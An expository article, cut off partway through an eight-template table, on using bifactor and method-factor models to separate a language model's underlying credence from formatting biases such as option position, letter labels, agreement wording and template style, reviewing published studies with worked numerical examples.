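# Bifactor and method-factor models of formatting biases in language model answers

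## What are a general credence factor and a method factor?

A language model's answer to a factual question depends on what the question is about and how it is laid out. Researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology to separate these influences. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many observed measures with a few latent (unobserved) variables, called factors. A general factor is one that all the measures share, while a method factor is one that some of them share because of the form of the question, such as the order of the options or a wording that invites agreement.

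When the measures are one model's answers about many propositions, the general factor may be the model's credence, its degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. The term "general credence factor" reflects the hypothesis that one number per proposition accounts for what the answers have in common. Someone could accept this hypothesis and still deny that the number should be called a credence.

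In an example with invented numbers, a researcher tests one model on the proposition that Rome is further north than Tashkent, which is true by a little over half a degree of latitude. The researcher presents the proposition in four formats and records the probability that the model gives to the affirming answer in each.

| Format | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The bare statement, then "True or false?" | 0.82 | 1.5 |
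| Two options: A. True, B. False | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| The same options reversed: A. False, B. True | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| "Rome lies further north than Tashkent, doesn't it?" | 0.88 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at even odds and has no upper or lower limit. Most models in this literature use this scale.

Averaging the four probabilities gives one estimate of the model's credence, 0.73, but the average depends on which formats are included. If a second leading question with the same answer replaced the reversed list, the average would rise to 0.83. A better approach is to estimate what the four answers share, but that requires more than one proposition.

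### The one-factor model

The simplest hypothesis is that a single quantity lies behind all four answers and that each format distorts it in its own fixed way. In words:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + unique part

In symbols, y_ij = α_j + λ_j η_i + ε_ij, where y_ij is the answer for proposition i under template j. A template is a fixed wording and layout into which a researcher inserts different propositions. Propositions are the units, the things the latent variable varies over, and the answer under each template is an indicator, an observed measure of the latent variable. The factor η_i is the latent variable and has one value per proposition. The intercept α_j is the constant part of a template's answers, and the loading λ_j is how strongly those answers respond to the factor. The term ε_ij contains whatever is peculiar to one proposition under one template.

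If a template has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8, a proposition with a factor value of 0.5 gets an expected answer of 1.4 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.80. A template that keeps all answers close to even odds has a low loading, and one that shifts every answer towards "true" has a high intercept.

The Rome example alone fits this model in infinitely many ways. The factor value could be 1.0, with intercepts of 0.5, 0, −1 and 1, or it could be zero, with the intercepts accounting for the answers entirely. The terms can be separated only with many propositions under the same templates, because the model then constrains how the answers vary together. If the variance of the factor is set to 1, the covariance between any two templates must equal the product of their loadings, λ_j λ_k, which does not depend on the intercepts.

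Even then, the factor's scale and zero point remain undetermined. Doubling the factor and halving every loading fits the data equally well, as does adding a constant to the factor and lowering the intercepts to match. Factor analysis alone can therefore recover the order and relative spacing of the propositions, but not their absolute level. Interpreting the factor as a probability requires anchoring the scale from outside. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do this by making the reasonable assumption that a language model's numerical probability reports centre on the latent value.

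### Local independence

The one-factor model also assumes that the answers correlate only because of the factor. Statisticians call this assumption local independence, meaning that the answers are statistically independent among units with the same value of the factor. In the standard illustration, from 1968, Lazarsfeld and Henry imagined asking 1,000 people whether they read each of two journals, A and B.

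| | Read A | Do not read A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read B | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Do not read B | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the two habits were unrelated, 200 people would read both journals (half of the 400 who read B), but 260 do. Among the 500 people with high education, 400 read A, 300 read B and 240 read both, which is exactly the number expected if the habits were independent (400 × 300 / 500). Among the 500 with low education, 100 read A, 100 read B and 20 read both, again exactly the number expected. Within each group, knowing that somebody reads A doesn't help predict whether they read B. Education accounts for the whole association. It would still do so if nobody had recorded it, and it would then be a latent variable.

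Here credence corresponds to education, and templates correspond to journals. If credence is the only thing the templates share, then among propositions with equal credence, a high answer under one template should not predict the answer under another. Any remaining correlation is local dependence, and it means the templates have something else in common.

### When a bias needs a factor

A formatting bias can enter these equations in two places, and most of what follows depends on which. For example, a model might have a position bias, a preference for whichever option comes first. Listing "True" first then raises the log-odds of "true", and listing "False" first lowers them by the same amount. The example uses four propositions, P to S, and ignores the unique parts.

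In the first table the pull towards the first option is 1 for every proposition.

| Proposition | Credence (log-odds) | Pull | Answer, "True" first | Answer, "False" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Q | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Reversing the list moves every answer by 2 in log-odds, a large bias that can take a probability from 0.50 to 0.88. But the two answer columns still have a correlation of 1, so the one-factor model fits exactly, with an intercept of 1 for one template and −1 for the other. There is no method factor here because the bias is the same for every unit, and a constant cannot correlate with anything.

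In the next table the pull is 2 for Q and S and absent for P and R.

| Proposition | Credence (log-odds) | Pull | Answer, "True" first | Answer, "False" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The bottom row is the same as before. An experimenter who reversed the options and reported only the average change would get 2 in both cases. But the correlation between the two answer columns has dropped from 1 to 0, although credence contributes to both columns as it did before. The covariance between opposite orders is the variance of the credence minus the variance of the pull, which here is 1 − 1 = 0.

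If each order has a second wording with the same pull as the first, one factor can no longer explain the covariances. The two templates with "True" first now have a covariance of 2, as do the two with "False" first, while templates with opposite orders have a covariance of zero. Under a one-factor model, each of these covariances is a product of two loadings. The covariances of 2 require all four loadings to be nonzero, so the covariances across orders could not be zero. Fitting the data therefore requires another latent variable, the position pull, with positive loadings on the templates that list "True" first and negative loadings on the others. The answers also show local dependence, because P and Q have equal credence but both wordings with "True" first give Q the higher answer.

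A bifactor model has room for both variables, since it lets every indicator load on the general factor and on one or more narrower factors as well. (If the researcher had used only templates with "True" first, a single factor would have fitted perfectly and half its variance would have been bias.)

Real biases will usually have a constant part and a varying part. The share of each has to be measured, and it depends on the scale used. A constant shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Someone analysing raw probabilities would therefore see a bias that varies across propositions, and might add a factor when an intercept on the log-odds scale would be enough.

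Smolin and Wilder's study gives an example in which the intercept explains a difference between framings. They posed what should be the same decision in three ways: act if the probability exceeds a third; act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm; or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. For yes-or-no decisions, they model the log-odds of acting as α_j + β_j × logit(z_i), where α_j is the intercept, z_i is the latent credence and "logit" means log-odds. The tipping point, where acting and not acting are equally likely, is the credence whose log-odds equal −α_j/β_j. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was framed as a bet. This shift in the tipping point is incoherent in the sense that the models fail to follow instructions, but it is compatible with a single factor behind all three framings, so it cannot by itself refute the hypothesis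 that the model has one credence per case.

### Propositions as units, models as units

In the within-model layout, which we have used so far, one model gives all the answers and each row of data is a proposition. Smolin and Wilder use this layout. They fit a separate factor model to each of nine language models in each of three domains, using 500 cases with 16 outputs per case. A case might be a patient who may have kidney disease or a player who may be the culprit in a game of Werewolf. The outputs are one numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. The factor varies from patient to patient, so it is a candidate credence.

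Much of the literature on factors in language models uses a different layout, with models in the rows and test items or whole benchmarks in the columns. In this between-model layout, the factor varies from model to model, so it can only be something like a trait or an ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports one factor that explains 75% of the total variance. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a dominant factor explains 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. A logistic curve in the logarithm of model size explains nearly half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.474).

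These general factors are not evidence for a general credence factor. A model's size is the same for every proposition, so it cannot explain why the model answers "true" to one and "false" to another.

Response biases change their role in the same way. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and wrote each response as

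x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where i is now a model, m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ_i the model's trait and b_i its tendency towards one end of the scale. The keying k_j is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, "I keep my cool". For any one model b_i is a constant, so in a within-model analysis it would vanish into the intercepts. Across models it varies, and there it behaves as a method factor. The covariance between a model's average answers to the two kinds of item is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so its sign reveals which of them dominates. Five of the 56 models gave the same number in reply to every personality item. Factor analysis of a single one of those models would be impossible, since nothing varies, yet in the between-model data their differences count as systematic variation and help to produce a factor.

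Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, offer an equation that covers both layouts. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as concreteness and morality, with five repetitions, and split each rating into

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

for word i, model j and repetition k. The term τ_i is the value on which the models agree for that word, β_j is the constant offset of one model, and ι_ij is how far that model departs from the consensus on that particular word. Now fix the model. The offset β_j joins the intercept, and τ_i and ι_ij merge into a single value per word that no analysis of one model can split. Fix the word instead, compare models, and the consensus τ_i becomes the intercept while β_j and ι_ij are left to vary. On average τ accounted for 32.1% of the variance and ι for 16.9%. Almost a third of the variation, then, could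 feed a factor within a model and could not contribute to any difference between models.

The distinction between intercept and factor also applies across models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) concerns probes, scores computed from a model's internal activations, that are used to detect whether the model registers that it is under evaluation. Most of the variance that does not come from the models themselves comes from the interaction between model and prompt, so different prompts rank the models differently. A prompt that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking. Researchers can fix such a comparison by adding prompts, but not by adding test items.

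Psychologists have argued over the same gap for decades. In 2003, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that in models of differences between people, the relation between a latent variable and its indicators does not hold within a single person. The philosopher Weinberger replied in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the subject. Borsboom answered in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger's argument shows how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

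Ergodicity holds when variables relate to each other within a person just as they do between persons. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a growing child gains weight too, though the two correlations need not be equal. Within-person and between-person correlations often differ greatly. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes work by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance correlated positively across people, while within individuals the correlation varied widely and for a few was negative. The parallel with language models is loose, because such studies usually take moments in a person's life as their units, and here the units are propositions. But researchers can put thousands of propositions to the same language model, each in a fresh context, so they don't need to infer the within-model structure by comparing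 models.

### Origins in 1937 and 1959

The bifactor model began as a theory of mental tests. Charles Spearman had proposed one general factor common to all tests, plus a part specific to each. Holzinger and Swineford (1937), in *The Bi-factor Method*, added group factors, each shared by two or more tests and uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another. In their worked example of 14 tests and 355 cases, the general factor accounted for 27.69% of the total variance, a verbal factor for 8.61%, mental speed for 7.88% and motor speed for 6.01%. These group factors were abilities, and nothing in the original method concerned question format. The meaning of the general factor also depended on which tests were in the set, and Holzinger and Swineford identified it with whatever Spearman's visual perception tests measured.

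Psychologists then neglected the model for years and returned to it only in the last two decades or so, according to *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?*. Researchers have since applied it to language models, mostly in the between-model layout. *AI Cartography* (2026) specifies a general factor for all benchmark items and another factor for each benchmark, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) adapts the 1937 pattern to estimate a language model's ability from fewer questions.

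*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is the classic statement of the idea that a factor could come from the method of asking. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines particular content with a procedure that could also be used to measure other content. One of its examples came from a study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, a different trait measured the same way, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, the same trait measured another way. If the investigators had used only the ratings, they could have mistaken the 0.74 correlation for evidence of a general good character.

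This is why they require several traits as well as several methods for a clear demonstration of method variance. The within-model layout usually falls short of this requirement because it has many templates but measures only one trait, the credence. Templates that reverse the bias, like the reversed option lists above, provide some of the missing contrast because they change the sign of the method's contribution without changing the content.

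Campbell and Fiske added that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. Their example was acquiescence (called agreement bias here), the habit of agreeing regardless of content. One tester may treat it as a nuisance, while another may want to study it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which marks 65 years of their framework, still lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the obstacles to using the framework. A statistical program can detect a second source of variation shared by some templates, but a researcher has to decide whether to call it a bias.

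## Which formatting biases do models show, and do they vary from question to question?

Researchers have concentrated on four features of a question's format: an option's place in the list, the letter that labels it, wording that invites a "yes", and minor style choices such as punctuation. All four can change a model's answers. Whether a bias needs a factor depends on whether its size varies from question to question, but most experiments report the effect as an average over a whole benchmark, which can't show that variation.

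### Separating position from label

Label bias is a preference for an option because of the token that names it, such as "A". In the usual multiple-choice layout, option A comes first and option B second, so a model with a label bias towards "A" gives the same answers as a model that prefers the first option. Swapping the text of the two options doesn't separate these biases, because A still comes first. The experimenter also has to swap the letters, which gives four layouts for two options.

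As an invented example, suppose that a model's log-odds of "true" for one proposition are the sum of three parts: the content (c = 0.5), a bias towards the first option (p = 0.3), and a bias towards the option labelled "A" (l = 0.7).

| Layout | Place and letter of "True" | Sum | Log-odds of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. True, B. False | first, A | c + p + l | 1.5 |
| A. False, B. True | second, B | c − p − l | −0.5 |
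| B. True, A. False | first, B | c + p − l | 0.1 |
| B. False, A. True | second, A | c − p + l | 0.9 |

The first two layouts give only the sum of the two pulls. Half the difference between their answers is 1.0, which could be all position, all label or any mixture. With four layouts, the average answer is the content, 0.5. The answers average 0.8 with "True" first and 0.2 with "True" second. Half of that difference is the position pull, 0.3. The same calculation by letter gives the label pull, 0.7. Repeating this for many propositions gives a separate p and l for each. The biases are candidates for factors if these values vary between propositions by more than noise would explain.

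In longer lists, reversing the options does not cancel every letter preference. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) estimates the letter preferences of open-weight models and finds that on four-option questions about half of the preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after a reversal. Its main measurements instead rotate the options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that every option appears once in every place. Rotation removes the advantage of any one place from the average, but an option's letter still changes whenever its place does.

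In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to older models such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. They collected 3,000 answers to each question, randomising the order of the options and the assignment of letters independently. On a question with k options, an unbiased model would choose "A" 1/k of the time and the first option 1/k of the time. Most models departed from these rates on most questions, and the preference for "A" tended to be stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in models with fewer than a few billion parameters. Both biases were weaker in larger models, but position bias weakened more with size.

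Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the label "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences, and they ran two follow-up experiments to test this. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common first word, small models preferred "I". When they used letters of similar frequency (R, S, N, L and so on), label bias fell somewhat but position bias became substantially stronger. Position bias therefore depends on the labels, so a researcher cannot measure p with one set of letters and assume it holds for another. In a factor model, templates with different labels might need different loadings on the same position factor.

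On the survey questions, content had little effect on the answers of base models (those without instruction training). After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer options, these models' answers were close to uniform on almost every question, so nearly all the differences between models' answers had come from order and labels. A factor analysis of such answers could easily find a dominant factor that has little to do with what the models believe.

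Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, reached a similar conclusion by another route, with 20 models and three benchmarks of exam and common-sense questions. Their measure starts from the share of questions that a model gets right when the correct answer is at a given letter. It is the standard deviation of those shares across letters, in percentage points, so zero means that the letter makes no difference. They then broke the link between letter and place in two ways, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the results were:

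| Layout | Bias on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | Bias on ARC | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions. After the letters are shuffled, "A" no longer marks the first option, so any remaining bias towards a letter is label bias. Nearly all of the bias remains. Removing the letters leaves only position as a source of bias, and the bias almost disappears. Most of the other models showed the same drop.

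This comparison is less clean than the crossed design, because a model without letters to choose from must answer in a different way. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote out the whole option, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the option texts. Some of the drop may come from this change. The bias that remained without letters also varied between models. It was negligible in a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters but still pronounced in the 30-billion-parameter version. In two Llama 2 models, the measured bias rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, possibly because the effects of position and label had been cancelling each other out.

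The combined effect could be large. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy ranged from 60.9% with the correct answers at D to 74.2% with them at C. Each model's preferred letters were moderately consistent across subjects, which suggests that part of the bias is constant within a model. Models that shared the same training data did not consistently prefer the same letters.

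### Position and label in recent models

Most later studies have returned to the usual layout, so their results reflect the combined effect of position and label. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions on a teaching exam and found that some models avoid D, whereas earlier work had stressed a preference for A. The paper acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of position from that of label. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o mini on 198 difficult science questions, with 100 trials per question. The model chose a wrong option at D with a probability of about 0.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for wrong options elsewhere.

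Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, cover the widest range of models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion), and include OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used MMLU in English and a parallel version in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. In each run they put every correct answer at the same letter, and reported the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters. The first two columns of figures below are for direct answers in English, without and with five worked examples in the prompt. The other columns are for answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step", with no examples.

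| Model | English, direct | English, direct, five examples | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
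| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues' results show that larger models don't always have less bias, although the paper concludes that greater scale substantially reduces it. The smallest model is the most biased in English, but Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answer directly in English, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than its smaller predecessor. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which is larger than the smallest model's. The non-English runs used 1,425 questions each, so chance may explain most of a two- or three-point gap there, but it can't explain a gap of twenty points.

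Putting five worked examples before the question also widened the gap, from 1.6 points to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, which would give the model a new preference. Part of a model's apparent bias may therefore come from the template, and two templates with the same examples would share that part.

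In English, the step-by-step instruction reduced the gap to about 5 points or less in all the models except DeepSeek-V3.2, which had little bias to begin with and where the gap rose slightly but stayed within that range. The same kind of instruction did much less for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that it lowered the model's bias from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and brought no improvement on ARC. Li and colleagues also ran two models in "thinking" mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and describe such models as nearly immune to position bias.

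That description rests on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 became visibly more even across letters in thinking mode, but DeepSeek-V4 was already close to even. Thinking mode also lowered DeepSeek-V4's accuracy, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to overthinking simple questions. The evidence suggests that long reasoning removes most of the effect on accuracy in these two models, and it is reasonable to expect the same of similar models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which models write multiple-choice questions and choose where to put the correct answer. Reasoning variants were less biased than their base counterparts, but larger size alone did not reliably reduce bias.

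### Do position and label vary with the question?

Gaps in accuracy are averages, so they don't settle this. Ok and colleagues get closer, with 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They call a question a flip if the model chooses a different option, by its text, under at least one of the rotations. A question that doesn't flip puts exactly one answer on each letter as the options rotate, so it can't make the overall distribution of letters uneven. It follows that

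unevenness of letters = flip rate × skew

where the unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, the flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the skew is the same standard deviation computed for the flipping questions alone. The identity is exact whenever every option appears equally often in every place. To take an invented case, a model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.03, and so does a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. An intercept estimated from the pooled answers might be about the same for both, although order changes the answers of the first model six times as often.

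The questions that flip are mostly those on which the model was nearly undecided. Typically, a randomly chosen flipping question has an 85% chance of having a smaller difference in probability between its two leading options than a randomly chosen stable one. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the pattern isn't simply due to models flipping on questions they fail. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. Zheng and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that when they corrected for letter preferences, the answers that changed were usually ones in which the model had little confidence.

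A constant shift in log-odds would produce the same pattern of flips, because it moves probabilities most near even odds. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the bias grows when the model is unsure, or that it varies across questions. In this invented example, the shift towards the first option is exactly 1 for all three propositions.

| Content (log-odds) | Probability of "true", listed first | Probability of "true", listed second | Change | Flips? |
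|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 | no |
| 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | no |

Only the undecided proposition flips, yet a single intercept per template would describe these answers perfectly. Evidence that flips follow uncertainty is therefore good evidence about which questions are at risk, and very little evidence for a position factor. (The same arithmetic applies to the models that reason at length. If reasoning makes a model almost certain of its answer, the pull could persist at full strength and still leave accuracy untouched.)

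Another of Ok and colleagues' results does point to real variation between questions. If the letter preference were the same on every question, subtracting it from all the answers would stop them from flipping. When Ok and colleagues subtracted an averaged letter preference, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter fell from 16.7 to 9.6 points, so the correction removed some real bias. But the flip rate hardly changed, because almost as many questions started flipping as stopped.

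Ok and colleagues give three possible reasons for the remaining flips and don't choose between them: the averaged preference may be a poor estimate, the preference may differ from question to question, or it may depend on the order of the options in a way that a fixed preference for each letter doesn't capture. The first seems the least likely, because Zheng and colleagues found that such estimates hardly changed between using 2% and 20% of the questions. The other two both mean that the bias is not constant, and differences between questions are the simpler explanation. A flip rate can't measure how large these differences are in log-odds, because it counts only the changes that switch the model's answer.

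### Agreement

A tendency to say "yes" is easier to isolate than a preference for a letter, because an experimenter can reword the question so that "yes" means the opposite. If a model accepts a statement, it should answer "yes" when asked whether it agrees and "no" when asked whether it disagrees. A bias towards "yes" will make the model appear to agree more under the first wording and less under the second.

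Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used both wordings and three others. He took two-way questions about legal texts from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some were properly legal, such as whether a contract clause is valid, and others were linguistic, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Each question appeared in five forms:

- a neutral choice ("What kind of clause is this?", to be answered "Valid" or "Void")
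- a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?")
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

The fourth is ambiguous, since "no" to a negative question can either confirm or reject the negative statement. Tjuatja and colleagues had relied on such wordings in an earlier test and found no consistent pattern, which was one reason Braun tested for the bias again.

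Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, answered every form. Braun concludes that in English they are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, while German and Polish show no clear pattern. People tend to lean the other way in surveys, by an estimated 10% or so. For example, when the neutral choice became a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o's answers equivalent to "no" rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394.

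The claim that the bias ignores meaning is harder to support, and Braun's published counts allow a direct check. The next table gives the share of English questions on which each model accepted the first alternative, for instance that the clause is valid. In the last column, the model accepts it by answering "no".

| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" (yes) | "Do you disagree?" (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
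| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A bias towards "no" should lower the middle column and raise the last one. In four of the five models, the last column is instead 20 to 30 points lower than the middle one, as a bias towards "yes" would produce. The two columns are about equal for GPT-4o. Braun reached the opposite result for this wording because he compared the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral choices for the second alternative, although "no" here stands for the first.

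Misreading the question might explain part of the difference. A model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" would also say "yes" too often if it agreed with most of the statements. That could explain the figures for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, but not those for Mistral or Llama 3.3 70B. When asked whether it agreed, Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 38% of the statements. When asked whether it disagreed, it should therefore have said "yes" to 62% if it read the question correctly and 38% if it overlooked the "dis", but it said "yes" to 92%.

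The neutral choice is also a doubtful baseline because it usually named the same alternative first. A preference for whatever comes first would inflate that alternative's count in the neutral column and make every yes-or-no wording look like a move towards "no". On the balanced comparison between "agree" and "disagree", the English results look more like ordinary agreement bias in four models and show none in the fifth. By the same calculation, the Polish counts lean towards "yes" in all five models and the German counts are mixed.

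Whether agreement bias varies from question to question is still unknown. Each model answered each wording once, with random sampling, so a changed answer to a single question may be chance. Braun's significance tests compare how many answers moved in one direction with how many moved in the other. Almost all the effects were significant within individual tasks as well as overall, so the bias isn't confined to one kind of question, but these tests can't distinguish a constant bias from a varying one with the same average. Recording the log-odds of "yes" for every question under both wordings would settle this. The bias toward "yes" on each question is half the sum of the two log-odds, because the effect of the content has opposite signs in them and cancels out.

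### Template style

Template style covers the remaining features of a template: the wording of the instruction, punctuation, spacing, capitalization and the answer format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) isolated the smallest of these. They wrote a grammar that changes a prompt's layout without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Passage:" with "PASSAGE" and a line break, or "(A)" with "[I]". They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst.

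The median difference between layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction training. It varied widely across tasks. A fifth of them had differences of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and several had differences above 70. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. Between the 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2, changing the layout turned a lead of at least two points for one model into one of at least two points for the other about 14% of the time.

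Two years later, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method compares the probabilities a model gives the permitted answers, and another searches the output for an exact string. Both can fail when a template leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with twelve templates and scored the answers twice, once with methods like these and once by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one.

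When a language model judge replaced the older scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on the harder ARC questions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Under the older scoring, its accuracy had ranged from 0.25 to 0.90. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A rule-based scorer for mathematics problems that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as the language model judge, so the instability comes from crude scoring rather than from automatic scoring in general.

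This criticism applies directly to factor models of credence, because the log-odds they analyse usually come from the probabilities of the permitted answers. If a template makes the model likely to start its reply with some other word, little probability is left for the permitted answers, and comparing them may reveal little about what the model would have answered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, for most questions, none of GPT-4's five most probable first tokens was an option letter until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. A style factor found in such data might be a measurement artefact that doesn't appear in the answers a user would see.

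Better scoring did not make individual answers stable, however. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Hua and colleagues report that Gemma 2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC questions, but on only 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Average accuracy can therefore barely move even when many individual results change, because the questions gained under a template offset those lost. The difference between the two benchmarks also fits the pattern for option order, in which answers change most where the model is least sure.

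Of all the results on style, these come closest to showing a bias that varies across questions, because a uniform shift toward or away from the correct answer would have changed the average. They don't establish a style factor, which would require several templates to push the same questions in the same direction, as all the templates with numbered options might. If each template instead affects a different set of questions, its effect belongs in the unique part of the model and tends to average out as templates are added. Hua and colleagues' agreement rates measure how often the twelve templates disagree, but not which templates depart from the rest together.

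## How is a bifactor model of prompts built?

A researcher has to specify in advance which templates share which influence to find out whether several templates push the same propositions in the same direction. This is easiest for features with two opposite settings. For example, the option that supports a proposition can come first or second in the list, carry the letter A or B, and require the model to agree or disagree. Crossing these three features gives eight templates.

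### Eight templates

Each template below presents a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The statement is that Rome lies further north than Tashkent in four templates and the reverse in the other four, where answering "Disagree" supports the proposition that Rome is further north.

| Template | Statement puts further north | Options, in order | Position | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
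| 1 | Rome | A. Agree, B. Disagree | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Rome | B. Agree, A. Disagree | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | Rome | B. Disagree, A. Agree | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Rome | A. Disagree, B. Agree | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Tashkent | A. Disagree, B. Agree | +1 | +1 | −1 |
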